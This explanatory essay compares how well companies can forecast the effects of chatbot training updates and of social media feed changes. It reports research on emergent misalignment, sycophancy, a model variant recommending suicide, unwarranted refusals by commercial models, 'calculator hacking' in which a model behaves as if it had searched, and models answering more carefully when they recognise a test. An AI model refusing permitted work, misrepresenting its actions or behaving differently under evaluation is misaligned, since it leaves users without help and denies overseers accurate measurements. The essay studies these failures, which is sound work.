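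A company that found sycophancy on one subject should therefore expect it on others. But it would first have to train the model and measure sycophancy on at least one subject, and OpenAI's launch tests in April 2025 did not measure it. For a new kind of fault, nobody would have worked out the line yet.

Other findings suggest that the spread follows some pattern. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning helped predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), developers could avoid much of the misalignment caused by training on insecure code by stopping earlier. This did not work for reckless medical advice, where the misalignment appeared early and the researchers could not separate it from learning the task.

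### From small experiments to commercial updates

The experiments on emergent misalignment probably exaggerate the danger of an ordinary update. Most of them used a few thousand examples that were all bad in the same way, whereas commercial data also contains many good answers. Good data can also reverse the misalignment. OpenAI's researchers trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then removed almost all of its misalignment with about 120 examples of secure code.

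Yet companies still find unexpected effects in their own models. While working on emergent misalignment, the same researchers discovered that a version of GPT-4o without safety training, which OpenAI used for internal evaluations, sometimes recommended suicide to users without being asked. They thought this behaviour had probably spread from OpenAI's training of that version to comply with every request. The goblins that spread from one ChatGPT personality to others were a harmless example from a public product.

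Murray and colleagues searched commercial models for answers that would have been suitable in another context. Of the 75 prompts ranked most revealing for each model, 100% drew an unwarranted refusal from both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, but only 1% did from Opus 4.5. The search selected these prompts for causing trouble, so the percentages don't measure how often users meet such refusals. The search doesn't require access to a model's internals, and a company could run it before release.

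The successful forecasts also come from small experiments. Chen and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning on datasets of 1,000 examples, whereas commercial updates also use reinforcement learning and combine many changes. If small experiments are too artificial to prove that commercial training is unpredictable, they can't prove that it is predictable either. The strongest evidence about commercial updates comes from tests of models that a company has already trained.

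### Testing a finished model on old conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI estimates a new model's behaviour before it reaches users. The company takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes that model's last answer and has the new model write a replacement. Automated graders then count the faults. The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

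The method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time when a fault's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between versions. For the kinds of fault that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also covers, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those prompts.

The researchers then fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, although they had adjusted the method after the model's release. Overall, these forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that each fault would stay as common as in the previous model. That assumption was hard to beat because many of the rates had hardly changed. For eight of the 11 kinds of fault whose rates changed substantially, the new method was more accurate than the assumption of no change.

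The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real service. They estimate that without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

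Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that such tests can find failures nobody has listed. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers' automated audit later found it in a simulation of that release. But this was a single case, and the fault was fairly common. Rarer faults are easier to miss. If a fault occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing an example.

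A model may recognise a conventional test and answer more carefully than it would answer a user, and this method reduces that risk. A detector based on GPT-5.2 identified at least 98.9% of conversations from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real ones. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. Outsiders can try the same approach with the public WildChat conversations. Predictions based on them about which of two models would perform better were correct 63.9% of the time.

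But each simulation covers only one new answer. It can't show how a user would respond to months of subtle agreement, or whether they would follow bad advice.

### Whether feeds are easier to foresee

The Facebook employee who warned about the weight of emoji reactions was right, although the company kept the weight. One correct warning is weak evidence that feeds are predictable, because employees of a large platform probably raise many concerns and journalists are more likely to report the ones that come true.

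The guess was still easier to make than a prediction that training a chatbot on insecure code would lead it to recommend crime, because a ranking weight has a known meaning while a training example has no fixed effect. Researchers now have a plausible explanation for the insecure code result, which is known as emergent misalignment, but they developed it afterward.

Once the new system exists, chatbot makers have the advantage because they can question the finished model at length before any customer uses it. Testing a new feed ranking on old posts does not show how users and authors will respond. Some effects of Facebook's 2018 ranking change, such as political parties adjusting what they published, could appear only after release.

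| What the maker wants to predict | Feed | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate change in output, before building the new version | Fairly easy for a changed weight | Difficult, with some success in small experiments |
| Immediate change in output, before release | Possible with stored posts | Possible with stored conversations |
| How users will react | Requires a live trial | Requires a live trial |
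| Lasting effects on beliefs or mood | Difficult even with a live trial | Difficult even with a live trial |

In this comparison, the effects of changing a feed are easier to foresee when engineers are choosing a weight. A chatbot probably has the advantage just before release, because more of what can go wrong already appears in its answers. Neither has a clear advantage for effects that develop slowly in users. The comparison somewhat favors feeds because it covers a change to only one weight. When a platform replaces the model that predicts its users' reactions, as X did, its engineers face some of the same uncertainty about training as a chatbot maker.

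Better forecasts alone would not have changed how Facebook responded to the employee's warning. OpenAI's expert testers also felt that something was slightly wrong with the flattering update to GPT-4o, but the company released it. Both companies had favourable measurements to weigh against people's suspicions. A forecast such as "35 cases per 100,000 answers" would be harder to dismiss than a suspicion, especially if the company had set in advance the rate that would stop a release. Williams and colleagues propose that developers publish such forecasts and later compare them with what happened. Platforms could do the same for changes to their feeds.
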